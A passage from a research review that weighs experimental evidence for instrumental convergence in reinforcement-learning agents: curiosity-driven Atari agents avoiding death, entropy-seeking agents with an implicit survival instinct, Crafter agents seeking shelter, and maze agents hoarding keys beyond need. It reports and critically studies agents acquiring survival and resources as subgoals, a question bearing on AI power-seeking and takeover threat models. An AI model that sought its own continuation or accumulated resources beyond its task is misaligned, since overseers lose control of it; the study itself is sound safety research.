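So these experiments give little support to the idea that an agent will accumulate control without limit. But the agents looked only a few steps ahead, and the block world was tiny. An agent that looked further ahead in a larger world might gain more by moving on.

Empowerment can also supplement a task reward. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to predict what the agent would sense next, only one of which was given the agent's action. The agent got a bonus based on how much the action improved the prediction. This improvement approximates the agent's control over what it senses.

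In a world of three rooms with unlocked doors, the agent with the bonus needed about 670,000 steps on average to succeed consistently, while the agent without it needed 6.7 million, counting runs that never succeeded as 10 million. In two other worlds, the agent had to fetch a key. The bonus made no significant difference in one of them, and in the other it cut the average from about 250,000 steps to 210,000, which was barely statistically significant over ten runs. A reward for control can therefore help an agent discover useful things, but it did not reliably speed up learning to fetch a key, even where the task required one.

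### Curious agents and the cost of starting again

Curiosity gives a cleaner test, because a reward for surprise says nothing about control or survival. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no other reward. A network predicts the result of each action, and the reward is the size of its error:

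r = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a compressed description of the next screen, and f(s, a) is the network's prediction of it. As the network improves, the agent gets less reward for familiar events, so it does best by finding situations the network can't yet predict.

Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game had ended, because it would have given their agent an unintended incentive to stay alive. A standard algorithm treats the end of a game as the end of all future reward. Prediction errors are never negative, so an agent rewarded for them would gain from prolonging the game whatever happened in it. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, dying became, for the agent, an ordinary transition to the first screen of the next game.

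The agents avoided dying anyway. Burda and colleagues explain that death sends the player back to the beginning, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, but losing the last life restores the original wall.

A calculation shows how much a reset could lower an agent's value. Suppose an unfamiliar screen gives a reward of 1, a familiar one gives 0, and γ = 0.99. An agent that will see something new at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If death first puts it through 50 familiar steps, the value falls to 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 61. If the algorithm had treated death as final, the value would have fallen to 0. If death had moved the player to an unexplored level, the value would have stayed at 100, so an agent stuck in a familiar place would have had a reason to die.

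The experimenters didn't penalise death in these games, although the game designers did by sending the player back. This makes the result some of the better evidence for survival as an instrumental subgoal. But the curious agent continues to act and learn after its character dies, so it is avoiding a setback rather than shutdown. The evidence that it avoids death also comes mainly from game scores and the researchers' observations, and scores can rise for reasons other than longer survival.

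Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with the better of the two main versions of φ. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they could do worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often suits games because designers reward progress with new sights. Environments that weren't designed to be interesting may not reward survival this way.

Two further tests show how little the agents' behaviour was directed at winning or reaching a goal. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that the game software malfunctioned. A player trying to win would have ended them. In a maze, Burda and colleagues installed a television and gave the agent an action that changed it to a random channel. The agent could never predict the next channel, so changing it kept generating reward and greatly slowed the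 agent's progress towards the goal. The television was rewarding only because of this unpredictability, which would have led an agent seeking empowerment to ignore it.

### Agents that keep their future varied

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should try to make its future path as varied as possible. Unlike empowerment, which measures what an agent could do, their objective rewards variety in what it does. The value of a state is

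V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ))].

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is in each state. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has chosen. The weights α and β set how much each entropy contributes to the reward. In most of the experiments β is 0, so the agent is rewarded only for varying its actions.

An agent that chooses uniformly among nine actions receives ln 9 = 2.20 nats per step, or a discounted total of about 220 nats with γ = 0.99. A dead agent can only stay dead, so it receives ln 1 = 0 at every step. The objective therefore makes death the worst possible state without an explicit penalty for it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct".

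The survival instinct depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a version that compares the agent's behaviour with a default of choosing equally among the available actions. In effect, it subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions from each reward, and they point out that the agent then no longer prefers states with more actions. Choosing equally among nine actions now earns ln 9 − ln 9 = 0, the highest reward possible, and being dead also earns ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. A random walk would therefore be the best policy, and dying would not reduce the agent's reward. DIAYN's reward has a similar weakness, since whether its agents gain from staying alive depends on a constant.

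Agents with the original objective did more than avoid death. In one test, an agent lived in four rooms, each with food in a corner. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to food. Once it had enough, it left and travelled through all four rooms. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved at random died before exploring much of the four rooms.

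The contrast between the first two agents shows how to recognise a resource that an agent values only as a means. The agent rewarded for variety used food as fuel and stopped seeking it once it had enough for its next journey. It also stored energy in a reserve of up to 100 units, which is closer to stockpiling than anything the block-world agents could do with a single block. Because the reserve was capped, we can't tell how much the agent would have stored without a limit.

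An empowerment-driven agent in the same world also went to food when its energy ran low. Otherwise it stayed near the middle of a room, where it could reach the most locations. So agents with three different objectives all collected food, although only one objective rewarded it directly. This is closer to a test of convergence than most experiments in this literature. Its main weakness is that a starved agent can't move, so it scores zero under the other two objectives as well.

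Another test put the agent, a "mouse", in a grid with a safe home, one source of food and a cat that killed it on contact. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. With plenty of energy it ran from the cat, but when it was close to starving it risked being caught. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the mouse with an agent that earned 1 point for every step alive. That agent nearly always circled clockwise, while the mouse used both directions about equally. The comparison can't show which goal better promotes survival, because the researchers added random actions to the second agent until the two lived equally long on average.

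The best policy in the grid experiments was calculated exactly, so the results support Goal Realization but don't show that an agent can learn to pursue its goal competently. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot by trial and error, counting a fall as death. It learned to stay up, walk, jump and spin. When they added food and the risk of starvation, it went directly to the food and then wandered off in varied directions. A learning agent can therefore discover these means too, at least when its objective gives it such a strong reason to stay alive.

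In one experiment, the agent could press a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet but not the agent. With β = 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time in the area where it had started. The agent gained nothing from confining the pet and used the lever only because doing so added variety to its actions. With β = 1, the agent was rewarded for the pet's unpredictable movements and kept the fence open nearly all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, though the agent would have had less reason to free a pet that moved predictably.

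### Food, wood and tools in Crafter

The worlds above contain one or two useful things. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a survival game with many more, built for testing agents. The agent must eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters. It can also collect wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds and use them to make tools, some of which it needs to collect the rarer materials. It sees a picture of its surroundings, with its health and possessions below.

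Hafner trained two agents without the game's reward, for 1 million steps each. RND earns reward when it fails to predict certain features of the picture. Plan2Explore learns a model of the world and plans to reach states where it expects to learn the most. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent did each listed action at least once. For comparison, it includes DreamerV2, which was trained on the game's reward.

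| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 |
| Build a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 |
| Eat a cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 17.1 |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 86.6 |
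| Sleep and wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 92.8 |

The agents trained without reward drank water about five times as often as the random agent and collected wood about twice as often. They sometimes used the wood to make tables and occasionally went on to make pickaxes, which require wood and a nearby table. They almost never went further. Hafner mentions stone swords among their occasional successes, but the measured rate rounds to 0.0%.

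He suggests that Plan2Explore ate and fought more often in order to live longer, but there is little evidence for this. It ate a cow in 0.7% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for the random agent, and defeated a zombie in 0.2%, compared with 0.1%. Both agents collected fewer saplings than the random agent, although saplings grow into food. Both also slept much less, although a player without rest loses health. A sleeping agent probably sees little that is new. The agents pursued survival selectively, if at all, and the reward for novelty explains their behavior better.

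Death was also less of a setback for them than for the Atari agents. Hafner used a training method that takes into account what happens after an episode ends, and Crafter creates a new map for every episode, so a player who dies doesn't return to a familiar screen, although the new map has the same kinds of terrain. Burda and colleagues' explanation implies that an agent rewarded for novelty should have less reason to stay alive in Crafter. The success rates are consistent with that, but they don't measure how long the agents lived.

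They also don't measure whether the agents stockpiled anything, because one piece of wood counts as much as fifty. There is some reason to doubt that they did. Each new item changes the picture, so the first few pieces of wood earn reward even if the agent never uses them, but later pieces earn less. Hafner notes that agents without a task may lose interest in an achievement after a few repetitions. Towards the end of training, RND averaged 0.7 points per episode by the game's own scoring, while the random agent averaged 2.1, although both figures varied widely between runs.

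The agent that most clearly provided for its future was DreamerV2, which was trained with the game's reward. After 50 million steps, it sometimes planted many saplings, defended them from monsters and ate the fruit. But the game gives points for the first plant eaten in each episode and for regaining health, so we can't treat growing food as purely instrumental. The agents without reward trained for only 1 million steps, and their 2021 results are weak evidence about what stronger novelty-seeking agents would gather. A better experiment would count the agent's possessions over time.

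### The argument that universal agents maximise empowerment

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that the most capable possible agents would seek control even if nobody rewarded them for it. The argument starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, weighs each by how well it fits past experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This requires unlimited computation. A related model, Self-AIXI, avoids searching through every plan by predicting its own future behaviour from a mixture of possible policies.

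Hayashi and Takahashi measure the gap between this mixture, ζ, and the best policy, π\*, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then write an estimate of the agent's empowerment as

estimated empowerment = −Σ KL(π\* ‖ ζ) + I,

where I is the information that the agent's actions carry about the future, and the sum runs over the steps ahead. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and the divergence falls to zero. This raises the right-hand side, so they conclude that an agent that learns to maximise reward also maximises empowerment. On this view, power-seeking comes from curiosity as well as from the usefulness of power for getting reward.

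The conclusion does not follow, because reducing the first term to zero does nothing to increase I. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four exits. One leads to a booth that gives a reward forever and has no way out, and nothing else gives any reward, so the best policy is to enter the booth. As the agent learns this, the divergence falls to zero and the estimate becomes exact, but the agent's potential empowerment over one step falls from 2 bits in the hall to 0 in the booth, where it has no control.

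The problem gets worse if *I* refers to the information in the agent's actual choices instead of its potential choices. If the best policy always takes the same action in a given situation, an observer who knows the policy learns nothing from seeing the action, so *I* is zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* stresses that potential empowerment doesn't depend on the policy. Improving a policy therefore can't raise it unless the policy takes the agent to a different state. The derivation also uses the policy, which chooses actions in advance, where it should use a distribution that infers past actions from their results.

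Hayashi and Takahashi add the divergence to Self-AIXI's objective themselves, with a weight λ, and setting λ to 0 recovers the original agent. The added term requires knowledge of the best policy, which the agent is still trying to learn. They acknowledge several idealised assumptions, including unlimited computation and an environment that the agent already considers possible, and report no experiments.

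The informal example is a choice between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both give the same short-term reward. An agent that seeks empowerment picks the first, but this assumes the motive that the argument was supposed to derive. AIXI would pick the first region only if it expected more reward there in the long run, which is the ordinary instrumental reason for seeking power. Whether it expects that depends on which environments it considers likely and what its reward is for.

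## Subgoals that emerge from training on tasks

Agents that learn subgoals from a task reward come closer to testing Goal Pursuit than agents rewarded for control or given a criterion such as betweenness, because nobody tells them which states are useful. If they single out doorways, tools or shelter, the task must have made those things worth reaching.

However, most of these experiments train one agent on one task, so they can show that an agent learns a useful means without being told to, but not that the means is convergent.

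### Options that follow the reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the option-critic, which trains each option's policy and stopping rule directly on the task reward. The designer chooses only the number of options, and no option gets its own reward for reaching a particular state.

The stopping rule depends on a comparison. Suppose the agent arrives in state s while following option ω. The value of being there is

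U(ω, s) = (1 − β) · Q(s, ω) + β · V(s),

where β is the probability that the option stops in s, Q(s, ω) is the expected return if it continues, and V(s) is the expected return if the agent chooses again. If continuing is worth 0.70 and choosing again is worth 0.78, a β of 0.5 gives 0.74 and a β of 0.6 gives 0.748, so training raises β in that state. If continuing is worth more than choosing again, training lowers β and the option lasts longer. Researchers still use this rule: *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies it to neural networks made up of many specialised parts.

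Bacon and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms. The agent started in a random cell and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A third of its moves went in a random direction. With either four or eight options, the learned options were most likely to end near the doorways. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two standard learners that used only single actions.

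This is better evidence that agents find doorways useful than a betweenness calculation is, because the method does not refer to doorways or to the map. But the goal was in a doorway for the first 1,000 episodes, which may have caused some of the stops there. A stopping place is also weaker than a subgoal in the usual sense, since the option was never trained to reach it and the agent learned only that a doorway is a good place to reconsider which option to use.

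In other environments, the options looked less like routes to useful places. In a pinball maze, the agent regularly switched to one option near the goal. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface for air, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the up button and the other for sequences that included the down button. The agent may have used the first option to surface for air, but Bacon and colleagues report only the direction of movement, and players also move up and down to aim and dodge.

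### Why the options tend to collapse

Options trained only on the task reward often degenerate. Kamat and Precup's *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) lists three ways this happens: the options shrink to single actions, one option handles the whole task, or several options become nearly identical.

The shrinking follows from the stopping rule. If the agent always picks the best available option when it chooses again, V can't be lower than Q, so continuing is at best as good as stopping. Any error in the current option then pushes training towards stopping it sooner. Bacon and colleagues countered this in their Atari experiments by adding 0.01 to the estimated advantage of continuing, so that an option carried on if its value was within 0.01 of the best. In 2018, Jean Harb and others turned this kind of margin into a "deliberation cost", a penalty for switching. *Learnings Options End-to-End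 for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets the penalty as how much better another option must be before it replaces the current one.

Kamat and Precup instead reward options for behaving differently from one another, and make them more likely to stop where their choices of action differ most. They score each state by how many standard deviations its difference is above or below the average for recently visited states. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a doorway with a difference of 0.9 scores +2, so training raises the chance of stopping there. An open cell with a difference of 0.4 scores −0.5, so training lowers the chance of stopping there.

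Their options also stopped around the doorways, and the agent adapted faster than option-critic when the goal moved. On simulated bodies, the agent kept using both of its options, whereas in option-critic one option dominated. The method also made learning slower at the start.

These remedies make option-critic more useful but weaken it as a test of instrumental convergence. Kamat and Precup expected options to differ most at doorways, so their stopping rule again builds in a designer's idea of a good stopping place. The version trained only on reward is the better test, and its tendency to collapse suggests that an agent with one task has little need for lasting subgoals.

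### What many tasks have in common

Wan and Sutton (2022) point out in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* that when an agent has only one task and is penalized for switching options, it minimizes the penalty by using a single option that solves the whole task. That option is unlikely to help with anything else, so they train on more tasks than there are options. Because the agent can't keep a separate option for each task, it does best with options that cover the parts its solutions share.

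Their objective adds up the agent's returns on all the tasks and subtracts a small penalty for every option the agent has to consider while doing them. They illustrate it with two rooms joined by a hallway cell. The agent starts in the left room, each of four tasks has its own goal in the right room, and every step gives a reward of −1. The agent has the usual four moves and one option to learn.

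The best option leads through the hallway and stops in the first cell of the right room, which is the last place where a single plan suits every task. If it stopped in the hallway, the agent would have to make an unnecessary decision to go right in all four tasks. If it went past the first cell, its next move would be wrong for at least one of the goals.

When Wan and Sutton trained an agent on several tasks in a four-room environment, its options seemed to travel to the entrances of rooms and end there. On their objective, these options did as well as two hand-designed options that circled the rooms in opposite directions and stopped on entering each one. This result is almost a small-scale example of the instrumental convergence thesis. It is also nearly the opposite of what happens in DIAYN's guessing game, which favours skills that overlap as little as possible.

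So a learner with several goals can learn a shared subgoal without being told to look for bottlenecks. But this result depends largely on the limit on the number of options. With an option for every task, the agent would not need to share them, and separate agents with one goal each might cross the same entrance without learning an option that ends there. The goals also differ only in location. If they had all been in the left room, an option that led to the right room would have been useless.

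Researchers have also trained neural networks on many tasks. Kevin Frans and colleagues' Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies (2017) alternates between training a shared set of low-level policies and training the higher-level policy that uses them. MODAC, which Veeriah and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts its low-level policies according to how much they help the agent solve its tasks. Both methods need people to specify a varied set of training tasks, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to other tasks. Any recurring subgoals would partly reflect which tasks they chose.

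Nobody appears to have measured the POWER or empowerment of the states where options end when they are learned from task rewards. On the nine-state, two-room map, Wan and Sutton's option would end in cell B1, just inside the second room, where a far-sighted agent has almost the same POWER as anywhere else. A measurement would be more informative in a maze with one-way doors or a state that switches the agent off.

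### Managers and workers

In feudal methods, a manager network sets subgoals for a worker network, so researchers can look at the subgoals directly. FeUdal Networks, a 2017 system by Alexander Vezhnevets and others, works from images and rewards the worker both for the task and for following the manager. The worker could learn the task without the subgoals, so it is hard to tell how much they contribute. HIRO, which Ofir Nachum and others introduced in 2018, rewards the worker only for getting close to the subgoal and trains the manager on the total task reward collected while each subgoal is in force. In many HIRO experiments, the subgoals are positions on the floor, so the manager can send a robot to where a key lies but can't select "have the key" as a subgoal.

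*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction with an agent called Director. Director learns a model of its environment that compresses what the agent has seen into a list of 1,024 numbers. A second network compresses each list into eight symbols with eight possible values each, which leaves about 16.8 million combinations. Every eight steps, the manager picks one combination, and the network expands it back into a full list of numbers, which becomes the worker's subgoal. The worker gets more reward the more closely the current state matches this subgoal, and it gets none of the task reward.

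Director's manager learns from the task reward plus a novelty bonus with a tenth of the weight. The bonus is high in states that the compression network reconstructs poorly, which are usually unfamiliar. Director's subgoals therefore don't come from the task alone, though the designers did not specify any kind of place or object to look for.

Director solved four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot that saw only through its own camera and got a reward only while touching the goal. DreamerV2, a similar agent without a manager, solved only the smallest maze. Director also learned to press up to six coloured pads in the right order, with no reward until the sequence was complete.

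### What the decoded subgoals show

Because Director's model can turn its lists of numbers back into pictures, Hafner and colleagues could see what the manager had selected:

| Environment | What the task rewards | Subgoals in the decoded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maze | Touching the goal object | A coloured wall halfway, then the goal object, then the wall behind it |
| Three-dimensional maze | Collecting an object, after which the agent teleports | The teleport animation |
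| Arena with good and bad objects | Collecting the good ones | Good objects, with bad ones avoided |
| *Pong* | Scoring points | A higher number on the score display |
| Walking with a two-legged body | Walking | A forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground, and a moving floor |
| Crafter | First-time achievements and health | More wood and stone, wooden tools, a cave with stone and coal, shelter at nightfall |

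Most of these subgoals are close to the reward. In *Pong*, the manager in effect sets winning as the worker's goal, and the worker learns how to achieve it. Hafner and colleagues find that the manager often does this when a task is easy for the worker. In the robot maze, the manager selected more intermediate places early in training and fewer once the worker could reach distant ones. A landmark such as the coloured wall was therefore a subgoal only while the worker needed it, as Bostrom would expect of an instrumental aim.

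Crafter is the only one of these environments with resources to gather and a night to survive, and the manager selected subgoals related to both. Some of the pictures it selected showed more materials and tools in the inventory at the bottom of the screen. As night fell and monsters were about to appear, it selected pictures of a small cave or an island where the agent could hide.

The reward accounts for much of the gathering. As Hafner describes the game, the agent gets 1 point the first time in each episode that it collects wood, collects stone or makes a wooden pickaxe. Only wood and stone beyond the first piece of each are purely a means, since further tools require them. Hafner and colleagues don't report how much wood the manager aimed for, or whether it stopped aiming for wood once the agent had its tools, so we can't tell from the pictures whether it would stockpile.

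Shelter is a better example of an instrumental subgoal, because the game gives no points for entering a cave, though it subtracts 0.1 for every point of health lost. The agent has at most 9 health points, so dying directly loses it at most 0.9, but it also loses a full point for each achievement it would have gone on to reach. Hiding also makes it safer to sleep, and waking up counts as an achievement. Staying alive therefore lets the agent earn more reward, and Director's manager apparently learned to choose subgoals that keep it alive. By contrast, the agents trained in Crafter without a task reward seldom got beyond gathering wood and building a table.

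An agent can learn to take shelter without explicit subgoals. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it also hid in caves at night, and it even dug its own and closed the entrances with stones. But Director and DreamerV2 had the same reward in the same game, so their behavior shows that shelter is useful in Crafter and that learners can discover it. It doesn't show that agents with different goals would seek shelter. Director's other tasks don't show this either, since each takes place in a separate world and they have no resource in common. A test would have to train managers on unrelated goals within Crafter, such as finding diamonds or staying near water, and check whether all of them select wood and caves.

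The pictures also need careful interpretation because each subgoal specifies a complete state. A picture with a fuller inventory includes some terrain, health and time of day, whether or not the manager's choice depended on them. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future managers specify only the relevant parts. They infer what mattered in Crafter from a few example episodes and give no count of how often the manager selected each kind of subgoal.

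### Whether the choice of subgoal matters

Hierarchical agents can learn faster than ordinary ones for reasons other than well-chosen subgoals. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) found one such reason in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

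Nachum and colleagues first tested whether using subgoals to choose actions makes the task easier to learn. Alongside HIRO, they trained an agent that had no subgoals and controlled the robot's joints directly, and they took 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience. Once this agent also learned from rewards summed over three steps, it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the simple maze. Most of HIRO's advantage had therefore come from the experience it collected.

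They then tried to collect equally good experience without a manager:

- "Explore & Exploit" switches between two policies, one that learns the task and one that practises reaching randomly drawn positions. It matched the hierarchical agents on every task except the one that combined a block with a maze.
- "Switching Ensemble" switches at random among five policies that all learn the task, and has no subgoals at all. It fell short only where the robot had to push a block out of its way.

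With both methods, the agent usually did better if it stuck with one policy for several steps before switching, largely because this sustained its exploration. Nicholas Jong and others had reached a similar conclusion about options in 2008, although in their experiments the benefit depended on options designed with a lot of knowledge of the task.

This weakens a common argument for convergent subgoals. If random positions work about as well as the ones a trained manager selects, better learning is not evidence that the manager found important intermediate states. Researchers have to examine the subgoals themselves, and ideally replace them with random ones, as Şimşek and Barto did for betweenness.

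Nachum and colleagues caution that their results cover only a few designs and tasks, and that they did not test whether subgoals help an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks. Transfer is mainly where subgoals that are useful for many purposes should help. Their subgoals were also positions, so the results provide little evidence about tools or shelter. Director's results fit Nachum and colleagues' explanation. In a robot maze, Director learned successfully only if the manager received the novelty bonus. It did worse when the worker received the bonus too, because the worker's leg movements became chaotic.

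### Keys collected beyond need

The most direct evidence about resources comes from an experiment with no explicit subgoals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. An agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

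The agents took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. This behaviour lowered the agents' discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, for example, spending 20 steps on a useless key before opening a chest reduces the chest's discounted value from 1 to about 0.82.

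Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They suggest that the agents learned to collect as many keys as possible and open chests along the way. In training, this worked about as well as aiming only to open chests, and keys may have been easier to learn about because the agents found keys more often than they opened chests.

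Collecting keys was instrumental in training, but collecting surplus keys in the test was not, so instrumental convergence doesn't explain the hoarding. The experiment suggests that an agent can come to value a resource for itself because it was always useful during training. If the concern is that machines will acquire too much, this could be worse than a purely instrumental interest, because it would persist even when the resource had no use. But the agents had only one task and keys only one purpose, so the experiment can't show that agents with different goals would all hoard.

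Thorstad grants that such mistakes happen, but he expects the range of misgeneralizations to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, as he thinks it does in people. He doubts that a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge would start hoarding keys. When he put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, it replied that collecting keys without opening chests would be counterproductive.

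Experiments with more varied training partly support him. In the game *CoinRun*, the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

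Agents' tendency to collect too many keys was harder to correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used its own version of the task, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. Under standard training, agents kept collecting too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes also had surplus keys. This is partly because hoarding has little effect on the average score when such mazes are rare. If 1% of mazes have surplus keys and hoarding lowers an agent's score in those by 0.3 of the maximum, its average loss is only 0.003 of the maximum, which training can easily fail to correct.

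They also tried choosing the training mazes by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. In principle, this exposes hoarding however rare the surplus is, because it selects the mazes where hoarding lowers the score most. Given the exact best score, the stronger of their two methods prevented hoarding even when surplus mazes were very rare. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than standard training. The agent seldom scored high by chance in mazes with few chests, so its mistakes there looked smaller than they were.

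Broad training therefore helps if it includes enough situations in which the resource is useless. Varying the layout of the mazes did not prevent hoarding in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. Text about every subject probably includes many situations in which a given resource is useless, which favours Thorstad's view. His exchange with GPT-4o is weaker support, because it tests whether a model can recognise the mistake when somebody describes it. The agents in the mazes had to recognise, while acting and without being told, that they had enough keys.

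Thorstad's argument about the scale of the problem is stronger. He notes that no known example of misgeneralization comes close to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. An agent that hoards keys in a maze, for example, takes them from nobody and only lowers its own score.

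## Subgoals and empowerment in language-model agents

The agents that collected too many keys learned about keys only by training in the mazes, whereas a language model has learned from text, before it plays any game, that keys open doors and that hungry characters need food. Researchers now use this knowledge to choose subgoals or define rewards for agents that learn by trial and error. They have also begun to measure how much control language models have when the models themselves act as agents.

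### Subgoals from language models

One approach asks a language model to compare events. *Motif* (2023) applies it to NetHack, a dungeon game that reports events in short messages. The language model sees two messages and picks the one it prefers. A program then fits a reward r to many such choices, using

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

A message whose reward is 2 higher than another's should win 88% of comparisons between the two. Llama 2 70B preferred a message about a staircase to one about solid stone, because stairs may lead to progress. When asked about NetHack, an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described it as a first-person shooter. The quality of the reward depends on what the model has learned about the game from text.

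A language model can also score how closely a situation matches a written description, write the reward as a program, or choose the actions itself, as Klissarov and colleagues describe in their survey.

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, extended the comparison method to individual skills. They described five skills in words. One language model compared events against each description, and these comparisons produced a reward for each skill. A larger model wrote code for when each skill could start and should stop. The researchers then trained the skills with reinforcement learning.

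| Skill | What the description asks for |
|---|---|
| Discoverer | Explore each level, collect items and survive encounters |
| Descender | Find stairs down |
| Ascender | Find stairs up |
| Merchant | Find shopkeepers and trade with them |
| Worshipper | Find altars and check whether items are cursed |

A language model combined the finished skills without further training. This agent reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46% of attempts, while a language model that chose every game command itself got there in 0.1%. Collecting and surviving are on the list only because people put them there. Klissarov and colleagues connect the two staircase skills to the older research on bottlenecks, which makes sense because an agent normally needs the stairs to change levels.

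*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also leaves the choice of skills to the designers. It compares language models that choose single NetHack commands, models that choose skills from a fixed set of 78, and models that can choose either.

The 2023 system Voyager lets a language model write its own skills in Minecraft. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Voyager learns to craft items and explore by writing code for an interface that already handles basic movement. The paper's own system instead trains its skills by reinforcement learning. A language model reads the manual of Craftax, a survival game modelled on Crafter and NetHack, and proposes skills, listing what each one requires and changes. Making an iron pickaxe, for example, requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, wood, coal and iron. A planner orders the skills, and an agent learns them one at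 a time. The language model then compares its proposals with successful runs and corrects them.

The first proposals required the agent to collect 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before looking for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the excess to assumptions carried over from Minecraft, such as a pickaxe needing three iron instead of one, though an observer could have mistaken it for stockpiling.

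Resource gathering among such subgoals is therefore weak evidence of convergence, since the model may only be repeating common advice. That advice gives some support to Goal Realization in worlds like those people write about. But finding it in several models adds little support, because they learned from much the same text.

The corrections are more informative because they come from the game. One task in Craftax is to eat a plant that takes about 600 steps to ripen. The manual doesn't explain that the agent has to sleep, eat and drink in the meantime, and agents trained on the uncorrected proposal never succeeded. With corrections, they succeeded about 92% of the time. The system discovered from experience that survival was a means to this goal.

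Agents trained to find a diamond ate and drank only when they had to. They almost never made swords, which the task didn't require, while agents trained on all the game's rewards made them more than 80% of the time. Zabounidis and colleagues also doubled the iron needed for a pickaxe. The system with corrections detected that successful runs used more iron, and its success rate stayed at 86%, compared with 5% without corrections. The amount gathered changed with the amount needed, as expected if the resource is only a means, but this was not true of the agents that hoarded keys.

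But the system didn't train fighting, a useful skill, because successful runs never showed it to be strictly necessary. Its simpler version skipped fights on the surface and entered the dungeon in only 58% of attempts. Agents rewarded for every achievement entered it in 77% to 97%, partly because practice in combat helped them survive. This is a small example of Goal Realization without Goal Pursuit.

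### Long actions inside a sequence model

A model can also learn subgoals from recorded behaviour, without any text. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained sequence models on recordings of expert agents. These models predict the next item in a series, as language models do. The experts visited coloured places in a set order, moving on a grid or controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained what the experts observed and did, but no rewards or labels for where they were heading.

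In the grid world, Kobayashi and colleagues could still read an expert's current destination from the model's internal activity, with more confidence as the expert moved. They then froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to adjust this activity. At each step t, the metacontroller blends a newly proposed code z̃ with the previous code:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁.

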